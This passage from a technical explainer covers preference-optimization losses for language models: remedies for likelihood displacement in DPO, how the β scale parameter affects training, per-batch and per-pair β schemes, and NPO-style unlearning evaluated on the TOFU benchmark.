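Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem and leaves the loss unchanged. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues normalized CHES scores by length and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training with DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than training on the full dataset with a likelihood term added to the loss. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were compliant, as the theory predicts.

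The researchers got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A developer who relies on filtering may therefore have to discard most of a dataset, at least when the model wrote both responses. An alternative is to use better pairs. When Razin and colleagues skipped filtering and used responses from a varied group of models, with labels from human raters, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not fall.

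### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Other remedies weaken the downward push before it does damage. Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the log-probability itself. Whether training raises or lowers a token of probability π, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − π. The gradient therefore shrinks as training makes a token more likely and grows as training makes it less likely. DPO's logistic weight offsets this growth, but it works poorly for near-identical pairs.

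The bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss has a gradient that shrinks as training moves a token's probability in either direction. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.2, the gradient on its logit begins at 0.8 with either BNF or the plain log-probability, leaving aside a division by length. If the token's probability falls to 0.1, the gradient is 0.4 with BNF and 0.9 with the plain log-probability. At 0.02, the gradients are 0.08 and 0.98. BNF is not a pairwise loss, since it requires only labels of good and bad. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it was about as good as DPO and SimPO on two chat benchmarks and reduced performance less on four reasoning benchmarks.

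Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO keeps the pairwise form but replaces the penalty t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. The score of a response becomes its log-ratio divided by t. If the chosen response's probability stays the same and the rejected one's log-probability falls by 5.5 nats, the scaled margin at β = 0.01 is about 13, and the logistic weight is about one in a million. DPO reaches the same weight only at a margin of over 1,300 nats. SquaredPO therefore has little further effect after a moderate fall.

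They compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the original.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. A win rate of 51% is also hardly an improvement on the original model. In this experiment, the new loss mainly prevented the damage from training too long, and stopping DPO after one epoch worked just as well.

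Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than a conventionally trained one, with ChatGPT as judge preferring its answers 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. After six epochs, these figures fell to 67% and 54%.

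## The scale parameter

Most of the examples so far used β = 0.1, but the values below range from zero to 2,500. Some researchers say a larger β makes updates stronger, and others say it makes them weaker. Each description fits part of a training run, because β affects training in three ways.

### Price, noise and step size

In the derivation of DPO, β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger β gives an optimal model that stays closer to it. Kruzhilov writes this weight as λ to distinguish it from the β in the finished loss.

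The two differ because of the judge's noise. If s is the scale of the judge's random errors, in the same units as the reward, then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ((λ/s) · Δ), so β = λ/s

The usual convention of s = 1 hides the distinction between λ and s. Comparisons can determine only the ratio λ/s, since λ = 0.1 with s = 1 gives exactly the same loss as λ = 1 with s = 10. A developer who halves β could interpret the change as halving the penalty on KL divergence or as doubling the judge's noise, and the preference data are compatible with both.

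For a fixed λ, a more consistent judge has a smaller s and therefore a larger β. A perfectly consistent automatic checker has s = 0, which would make β infinite.

The third effect has to do with step size. The β in front of the loss's derivative, −βσ(−βΔ), multiplies every update. Before training the margin is zero and the derivative is −β/2. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients in runs with β between 0.0005 and 0.01 and found that they were proportional to β to within about 2%. With plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first step, exactly as halving the learning rate would. (The learning rate is the number that multiplies the gradient in each update.)

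This multiplier is arbitrary. The derivation doesn't require it, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. For example, the squared loss (Δ − 1/(2β))² has a derivative of −1/β at the start of training, so a smaller β gives larger steps. Multiplying this loss by β² gives (βΔ − ½)², which has the same minimum but a starting derivative of −β, so a smaller β gives smaller steps.

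### Why papers disagree about a larger β

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) describes low values of β as allowing aggressive updates and high values as conservative. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the opposite, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the model closer to the reference. The table compares the push on a pair, βσ(−βΔ), for two values of β.

| Margin Δ (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
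|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

The larger β gives a gradient five times as large at the start. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 5 nats, and beyond that the larger β's gradient is almost zero while the smaller β still increases the margin. He et al. are right about the early steps and Wu et al. about where a long run ends up.

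Differentiating a pair's gradient weight, βσ(−βΔ), with respect to β shows that a slightly larger β increases the weight when βΔ is below about 1.28 and decreases it when βΔ is above that. At β = 0.1, the threshold is a margin of about 12.8 nats. A pair can cross this threshold during training as its margin changes.

The names for β are confusing for a similar reason. He and colleagues call it a temperature, while *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) calls it an inverse temperature. A temperature divides scores before they go into an exponential, and a high one flattens the resulting probabilities. β is a temperature in the formula for the optimal model, where it divides the reward, and an inverse temperature in σ(βΔ), where it multiplies the margin.

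### Where training stops

The final margin on a pair that always has the same label depends on when training effectively ends. Kruzhilov models this with a tolerance τ. Updates on a pair become negligible once the push falls below τ, which stands for everything that ends progress in practice: the randomness of small batches, a learning rate that decays over time, and a limited number of steps. Setting the push equal to the tolerance gives

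β · σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), this means 1 + exp(βΔ) = β/τ, and the stopping margin is

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The push is greatest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, even this first push is within the tolerance, and the model hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin rises steeply with β to a peak, then declines because a large β makes the push fade at a small margin.

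Δ_stop peaks where its derivative with respect to β is zero. With v = β/τ − 1, this condition is log v = 1 + 1/v, which has one solution, v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ.

Take τ = 0.0006. The dead zone then extends to β = 0.0012.

- At β = 0.001, the first push is 0.0005, which is below the tolerance. The formula predicts no movement.
- At β = 0.002, β/τ − 1 is 2.33, its logarithm is 0.85, and the stopping margin is about 424 nats.
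- At β = 0.01, β/τ − 1 is 15.7, its logarithm is 2.75, and the stopping margin is about 275 nats.

The margin peaks at 464 nats, near β = 0.00275. A fivefold increase in β from 0.002 to 0.01 lowers the margin by about a third, whereas at the optimum for noisy labels the same increase would divide it by five. These figures describe a single idealized pair. Real datasets contain many pairs that affect the same parameters, so the formula predicts how the margin varies with β up to an unknown constant factor.

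### A sweep over β

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset with about 36,000 training pairs ranked by people. Each run lasted six epochs and used the same learning rate for every β. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights and makes no other adjustment. The table compares some of the results with the formula's values for τ = 0.0006.

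| β | Formula's margin | Measured mean margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The run with β = 0.002 ended further from the reference than the run with β = 0.01, which fits the usual reading that a smaller β allows more movement. But the runs with still smaller values barely moved, which contradicts that reading.

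From β = 0.002 to β = 0.04, the measured mean margin is between 27% and 33% of the formula's value, so the formula's shape fits well over a twentyfold range, though less well at the ends. At β = 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone, the mean margin still reached 28 nats, and Kruzhilov notes that random variation between batches can move a model even there. The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks because the tolerance τ was estimated from the same sweep. The position of the peak gives τ ≈ 0.00060 and the shape of the whole curve gives 0.00064. This agreement shows that the model is self-consistent but doesn't test it on new data.

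The β at the peak is not a recommended setting. In Kruzhilov's analysis, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate would halve both τ and the β at which the peak occurs. The peak also only shows where the model moves furthest, and moving further doesn't necessarily make a model better.

### Equal losses, different models

The standard loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities twice as much. Comparing the losses of runs with different β can therefore be misleading.

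Kruzhilov demonstrated this by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with two settings. One setting had half the β and twice the learning rate of the other. The figures are averages over four repetitions with different random seeds. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, judged by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| After six epochs | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
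| Loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate, corrected for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Win rate, uncorrected | 41.5% | 61.4% |

The two models had almost identical losses, but one had a KL divergence about three times as large and a corrected win rate about 14 points lower. That model also did slightly worse on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. It followed every instruction in 78.2% of prompts, compared with 79.8% for the other.

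The losses match because both runs settle near the same value of βΔ. With SGD, each step is proportional to the learning rate times β times σ(−βΔ), and the product of the learning rate and β is the same in both runs. The margins therefore grow at about the same speed at first, so βΔ rises faster in the run with the larger β. That run's steps then shrink sooner, and βΔ in the other run catches up. Because βΔ ends up nearly equal, the run with half the β has about twice the margin.

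This argument treats the model's response to each update as constant, which it isn't. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs again had nearly equal losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten. On HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset of human preferences, the losses matched only approximately, differing by up to 0.03 on held-out pairs during training, but the KL divergences still differed by a factor of two to three.

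A developer who chooses β by comparing validation losses across several values is comparing numbers on different scales. Kruzhilov compared the HelpSteer3 runs by computing every model's loss on held-out pairs with β set to 1, regardless of the value used in training. Differences in that loss reflect only how far apart the models put the two log-probabilities.

### How AdamW masks the effect

Most of these experiments used plain SGD, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. If β multiplies every gradient by the same constant, the estimate changes by the same factor and the constant cancels.

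The cancellation fails only when gradients are tiny. AdamW adds a small number, 10⁻⁸ by default, to its estimate of gradient size before dividing by it, and at that scale the added number dominates. Kruzhilov estimated from the logs of two runs that it halves the first steps at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for one model and 10⁻⁵ for the other. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, while a model with β = 0.001 learned normally.

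Common β values, between 0.01 and 0.2, are thousands of times higher than these thresholds. A developer using AdamW with a β in this range is unlikely to reach the dead zone and can expect a smaller β to let the model move further. The SGD results mainly help explain what β does.

The evidence also comes from small models. Kruzhilov used four, each with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, on three datasets. All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. These runs don't show whether the curve has the same shape when training changes all the weights of a much larger model.

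### The centered softplus loss

The multiplier in front of the gradient is easy to remove. Kruzhilov subtracts log 2 from the DPO loss and divides by β:

loss = (1/β) · log[(1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2]

The function log(1 + exp(x)) is called softplus, and the subtraction makes the loss zero when the margin is zero. The derivative with respect to the margin is −σ(−βΔ). At zero margin it equals −½ for every β, so β now determines only how quickly the derivative approaches zero as the margin grows. NPO, a loss used for unlearning, has a factor of 2/β in front that cancels the multiplier in the same way.

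Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which of two models has the lower loss. Any model that minimizes the DPO loss for a given β therefore also minimizes the centered loss for that β. This also holds for the average loss over a dataset if every pair has the same β. If β varied between pairs, dividing each pair's loss by its own β would change the pairs' relative weights and could change which model is best.

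As β approaches zero, the standard loss approaches log 2 for every margin, and its gradient vanishes. The centered loss instead approaches −Δ/2, because log(1 + exp(−βΔ)) is approximately log 2 − βΔ/2 for small β. Its gradient with respect to Δ is then the same for every pair, however well separated the pair already is, and the loss has no lower bound. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, training with β = 0 was less stable than training with any positive value. As β grows without limit, which corresponds to treating the checker as noiseless, the centered loss becomes max(−Δ, 0), a hinge with zero gradient once the pair is in the right order.

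With the same tolerance τ, the new loss has a stopping margin of (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ). This margin falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone or peak.

With SGD, a centered run takes the same steps as a standard DPO run if its learning rate is β times the standard run's. The two losses also performed similarly in experiments. On UltraFeedback, the centered versions of the two runs above had corrected win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, each within about a point of its standard counterpart. On HelpSteer3, eight repetitions of each method gave 55.5% for the centered loss and 54.7% for DPO, and the difference was not statistically significant on any benchmark.

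The new loss is useful mainly for monitoring. In a shorter version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the centered training losses ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, while the standard losses for the two values overlapped.

### A different β for each batch

Using a single β treats every comparison as equally informative. Wu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH dataset of assistant conversations. They called the original pairs "low gap" because both responses were usually reasonable, and made a "high gap" version in which a small fine-tuned model wrote all the rejected responses. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data but raised it on the high-gap data.

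Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch of training pairs. Let M be a batch's average margin times a baseline β₀ of 0.1, and M₀ a running average of M over earlier batches. Then

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0.6 and a batch whose M is 0.5 above the running average, β rises from 0.1 to 0.13. The margin comes from the model in training, so the method needs no extra annotation. β-DPO also samples 80% of the pairs in each batch and favors those with margins near the running average, which tends to leave out mislabeled and very easy pairs.

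GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers on the HH test set with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Varying β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Wu and colleagues report relative gains of more than 10%, which correspond to 4.0 and 5.6 percentage points. Filtering accounts for more of the gain in the small model, and the varying β accounts for more in the large one. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 40.4% to 43.4%.

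Setting β separately for each pair by the same rule worked worse than leaving it fixed. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with a β set for each batch and 16.8% with a β set for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor per-pair result to outliers. A pair with an extreme margin gets an extreme β, and the margins spread out further during training. Averaging over a batch reduces the effect of these outliers.

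The results support varying β, but the explanation for them is less secure. Wu and colleagues say that a higher β makes updates on wide-gap batches more cautious. At any given step, however, a higher β shrinks the update only for pairs whose scaled margin is already above about 1.28, and it enlarges the update for the rest.

### A different β for each pair

He and colleagues fix β for each pair before training starts. Their method, SP²DPO, has other language models read each prompt with its two responses and rate the size of the difference in quality between 0 and 1. The same models also rate their confidence that the difference is real and that the label is right. The product of the two ratings, g, sets the scale:

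β_pair = 0.03 + 0.27 · g

A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 has g = 0.72 and a β of 0.22. A pair whose difference is a doubtful matter of style might get a β of 0.05. The default schedule combines ratings from three annotator models, each given three differently worded prompts, by taking the median over the prompts and then the average over the models. He and colleagues produced schedules this way for 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs.

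SP²DPO and β-DPO both give wide-gap pairs a larger β, but for opposite reasons. He et al. want clear errors to have more influence, while Wu et al. want to prevent overfitting to pairs that are easy to tell apart. SP²DPO also measures the gap differently, using an annotator's rating. Because this rating doesn't change during training, it can't set off the feedback between margin and β that harmed the per-pair version of β-DPO.

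Setting β separately for each pair has a different effect from weighting each pair's loss. Suppose most pairs have β = 0.1 and one important pair has β = 0.3. Tripling that pair's loss at β = 0.1 would give the same initial gradient with respect to the margin, 0.15 in magnitude. At a margin of 10 nats, the gradient is 0.081 with the weighted loss and 0.014 with β = 0.3. The larger β therefore gives the pair more influence early on, and less later, than it would have with β = 0.1. AdamW doesn't remove this difference, because it cancels only a factor common to all the gradients. RePS, a loss for training steering vectors, also has a weight that varies between examples.

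The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The fixed β is the best of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each model, and the random schedule draws each pair's β uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3. He et al. report no Mistral results for the random or default schedule.

| Model | Before training | Random β | Best fixed β | Default schedule | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
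| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68% | – | 32.57% | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The best schedule beat the best fixed β on two of the four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. But He and colleagues picked that schedule from at least nine candidates by its score on the same benchmark, while there were only three candidates for the fixed β. The default schedule, which requires no such choice, scored slightly below the best fixed β on all three models with a result. A developer who uses it can skip the search over β but must annotate the whole dataset.

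The default schedule beat the random one on all three models, which suggests that the ratings carry useful information. But a random schedule may have a different average β. Shuffling the annotated values among the pairs would have kept the average the same and shown more clearly whether it matters which pair gets which value.

### The units of β

The logistic function's argument has no units, so β must have the inverse of the margin's units. In DPO the margin is in nats, so β is per nat. If the score shrinks by some factor, β must grow by the same factor to keep the loss unchanged. Measuring log-probabilities in bits instead of nats would change β = 0.1 to 0.069.

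SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token, uses a β at least twenty times higher than DPO's usual 0.1. But if two responses have 200 tokens each, the difference between their averages is 1/200 of the difference between their total log-probabilities, so a β of 2 on the averages is equivalent to 0.01 on the totals, a tenth of DPO's usual value. For two responses of 20 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.1. No single factor converts between the two scales when the responses differ in length.

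Image generators use a different score. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and computing the image's exact probability is impractical. The image version of DPO instead bases its score on squared prediction errors, so an image scores higher if the trained model predicts the noise in it more accurately than the reference model does. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example scale of 2,500, which also includes a factor of 1,000 for the number of steps. Differences in squared error can be very small, but a scale of 2,500 turns a margin of 0.001 into a scaled margin of 2.5, the same as a margin of 25 nats gives at β = 0.1.

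A large scale parameter also multiplies the gradient, which makes training less stable. Li and colleagues report that existing methods need learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸ and a cap on gradient size to remain stable. Their method, Linear-DPO, removes the multiplier, as the centered softplus does, and can then use the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning. It also replaces the logistic weight with a linear one that stays above zero, and slowly updates the reference model toward the trained one. Linear-DPO scored higher than the earlier image version of DPO on all six measures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

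### Reading a reported β

A reported β is hard to interpret without the definition of the score. For DPO with summed log-ratios, 1/β is the margin in nats at which the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27 of its maximum. This margin is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Whether a run reached such margins depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a paper needs to report these too.

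Within one experiment that uses AdamW and ordinary values, the run with the larger β probably stayed closer to the reference. With SGD, the order may reverse if one of the runs is in or near the dead zone. Comparing β between papers is safe only if they use the same score and similar training settings. In either case, readers can't infer from β how noisy the judges were, because the loss depends only on the ratio λ/s.

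If a paper also gives the average loss L, a reader can work out a minimum for the average margin. Inverting the loss for a single pair gives

Δ = −log(exp(L) − 1) / β

Because the loss curve is convex, the average margin over many pairs is at least this large. For the two UltraFeedback runs, the formula gives an average margin of at least 38 nats at β = 0.01 and at least 19 nats at β = 0.02, even though their losses are nearly equal.

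Measuring the movement directly is better. Kruzhilov estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts and averaging their log-ratios, which takes little compute compared with training. The log-probability of the chosen response is also worth reporting, since neither β nor the margin indicates whether it rose or fell.

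## Unlearning with rejected answers only

DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, but a request to delete something from a model often includes only the rejected one. For example, Lena Hartmann, the invented novelist, can point to the sentence she wants removed but may have no replacement for it. Several unlearning losses therefore drop the chosen response and keep the rest of the DPO formula.

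### The task and its standard

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The data to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the training data, on which the model's behavior should stay the same, is the retain set. Success is judged against the retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model for every removal request would cost too much, so most methods briefly fine-tune the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

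Part of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian privacy rules that let people have their data deleted, along with worries about copyright and biological weapons.

A model can meet this standard and still answer the question. A model that had never been trained on text about Hartmann might still guess a birthplace, and it would give Ulm some small probability, as it would any German city. A model that can no longer say "Ulm" at all has unlearned too much, because it also differs from the retrained model.

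### TOFU and its two scores

Researchers can rarely check a method against a retrained model, because retraining takes the compute they want to save. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), in versions called Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10. Comparing against a retrained model is practical here because retraining only takes another round of fine-tuning without those authors.

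The first score, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each question. GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer and also wrote five wrong answers in the same form. For example, Carmen Montenegro's genre is historical fiction, and one wrong answer makes it romance. Each answer's probability is raised to the power of one over its length, which gives a typical probability per token. Then

truth ratio = average over the five wrong answers / value for the paraphrased correct answer

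A model that has learned the fact has a low ratio. If the typical token probability is 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.5.

Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Forget quality is the test's p-value. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

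A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. At the 0.05 level, a gap of about 0.30 still passes on Forget01, which has only 40 questions, while the limit is about 0.13 on Forget05, which has 200. Passing also means only that the test found no difference in this one ratio.

The second score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap with it (ROUGE-L) and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single very low value pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

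TOFU has lasted. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from November 2026, still reports both scores and describes the benchmark as widely used.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

The oldest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of each text, so gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set:

loss = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

Gradient ascent raises the usual training loss instead of lowering it. The loss can rise without limit because a log-probability has no lower bound. The gradient on a token's logit also grows as the token becomes less likely. DPO has a logistic weight that offsets this growth, but gradient ascent doesn't, so it pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing.

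Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. On TOFU, model utility soon dropped to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell as well. One collapsed model output "narr" over and over when asked who the first president of the United States was. Forget quality falls in such cases because gibberish is easy to tell apart from the retrained model's fluent sentences. In Forget01, gradient ascent performed best after the sixth gradient step. A developer could stop there, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping time across cases.

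Gradient difference adds an ordinary training loss on the retain set. This protects utility to some extent, but the model may still repeat nonsense when asked about the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues tried both methods and two others, and none reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even after ten epochs. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality were unusable.

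### NPO: DPO without the chosen response

Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts from the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

In unlearning, the forget-set answer is the rejected response. Let r be its log-ratio, with the model before unlearning as the reference model. Deleting the chosen response's term leaves −log σ(−βr). Zhang and colleagues multiply this by 2/β, which gives

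NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr) = (2/β) · log[1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β]

Deleting the chosen response's term from the loss is the same as setting that response's log-ratio to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the forget-set answer is then compared with an imaginary response whose probability never changes.

The gradient is W · ∇ log π(y|x), with

W = 2 · π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β) = 2σ(βr)

Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, but with the weight W fixed at 1. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore treats NPO as gradient ascent with a weight that depends on how far each answer's probability has already fallen.

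| Log-ratio r (nats) | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 |

A log-ratio of −20 makes the whole answer about 500 million times less probable. For an answer of 50 tokens, this is only 0.4 nats per token, which lowers a typical token's probability by a third. At −50, the loss has almost stopped pushing the answer's probability down.

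The factor 2/β cancels the leading β in the gradient, as in the centered softplus loss. As β approaches zero, 2σ(βr) approaches 1 for any fixed r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Without the factor, the gradient weight would be βσ(βr), which goes to zero with β, and plain gradient descent would stop updating the model. AdamW would compensate for this shrinkage if NPO were the only loss, but developers usually add a retain loss, and the factor then affects the balance between the two terms.

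The loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists this lack of a positive signal as NPO's weakness. The model often makes up an answer. For example, the father of Ji-Yeon Park, one author in the TOFU dataset, was an occupational therapist and the mother a meteorologist. After NPO with a retain loss, the model's answer was a blacksmith and a midwife. A retrained model would do much the same, but a company handling a deletion request may not want its chatbot to make up facts about a real person.

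### Linear and logarithmic drift

NPO's loss can't go below zero, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite log-ratio, so NPO keeps lowering the answer's log-probability, as gradient ascent does, but more slowly. Under NPO, the log-ratio falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps, just as DPO's margin grows on a pair that always has the same label. Suppose a step at full weight lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 nat. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 nats and NPO at β = 0.1 by about 53. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 10,000 and about 76.

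Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for binary logistic regression. There are n examples to forget, with inputs in at least n dimensions. The inputs are linearly independent, their lengths lie between fixed bounds, and the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by n, so they are nearly orthogonal. After t steps of size η, the distance from the starting model is

- between two constants times ηt/√n for gradient ascent
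- of the form √n · log(1 + constant · ηt/n), up to a constant factor, for NPO with η of at most 1.

The distance here is the change in the model's scores on the forget examples.

These assumptions remove much of what makes unlearning hard. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, lowering one prediction barely changes the others, but a language model uses the same weights for forgotten authors, retained authors and English grammar. The theorem, which also has no retain set, explains why NPO drifts more slowly, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model stays useful.

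### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs with each method and averaged the results over five seeds. On Forget05, only the NPO variants had a forget quality above 0.05. On Forget10, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent's scores peaked and then fell sharply, while NPO's forget quality rose over several epochs and levelled off.

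*Negative Preference Optimization* then tested larger forget sets than TOFU's designers had planned. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass when the forget set was 20% or 30% of the data. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the standard weighting. Multiplying the retain loss by 5 raised it above 0.05, with a utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90%. However, the paper's appendix notes that forget quality in these larger tasks still used only the questions from Forget10, so the score in the 90% task covers 20 of the 180 forgotten authors.

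On Forget10, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved utility, as expected, but surprisingly also improved forget quality. At a weight of 5, utility was higher still, but forget quality had dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers like those of a retrained model. The improvement in forget quality is less surprising given that the metric measures resemblance to a retrained model, which still writes well, so anything that damages the model's language can lower the score. The KL divergence from the original model on the forget set fits this explanation, since it settled at a moderate level under NPO and grew very large under gradient ascent.

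Models trained with NPO still lose some utility. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found an average loss of 17% over the three standard TOFU tasks, measured at the epoch with the best forget quality.

A retain term can also affect when in training the model performs best. Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with NPO at β = 0.5, using LoRA. Since LoRA leaves the original weights in place, they could switch off the added matrices to get the reference model, without keeping a second copy in memory. This let them add a KL penalty on the retain set with little extra memory. The table shows the competition's final score, which averages forgetting and retention, resistance to a test that detects training data, and general knowledge.

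| Terms added to NPO | After 10 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Retain loss | 0.516 | 0.429 |
| Retain loss and KL penalty | 0.327 | 0.507 |

The penalty slowed unlearning and delayed the decline. It didn't raise the best score, and the scores varied a good deal between seeds.

### Reference model bias

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024), whose authors include three of NPO's developers, argues that the log-ratio is the wrong score for forgetting because it measures how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting point, not how well the model still knows the answer. The paper calls this problem reference model bias.

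In one test, they split the Forget05 questions in half by answer length. After NPO, forget quality was 0.81 on the long-answer half and 0.58 on the short-answer half. This is thin evidence, because with 100 questions in each half, these p-values correspond to largest gaps of about 0.09 and 0.11 between the curves, and both halves pass easily.

The theory behind it is also incomplete. Fan and colleagues estimate that NPO needs fewer steps for longer answers, because a log-probability sums over tokens and a long answer gets a larger total push. That holds while β times the length is small. In their simplified equation, the number of steps needed to halve the typical token probability of an answer with L tokens is proportional to

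(2^(βL) − 1) / (βL²)

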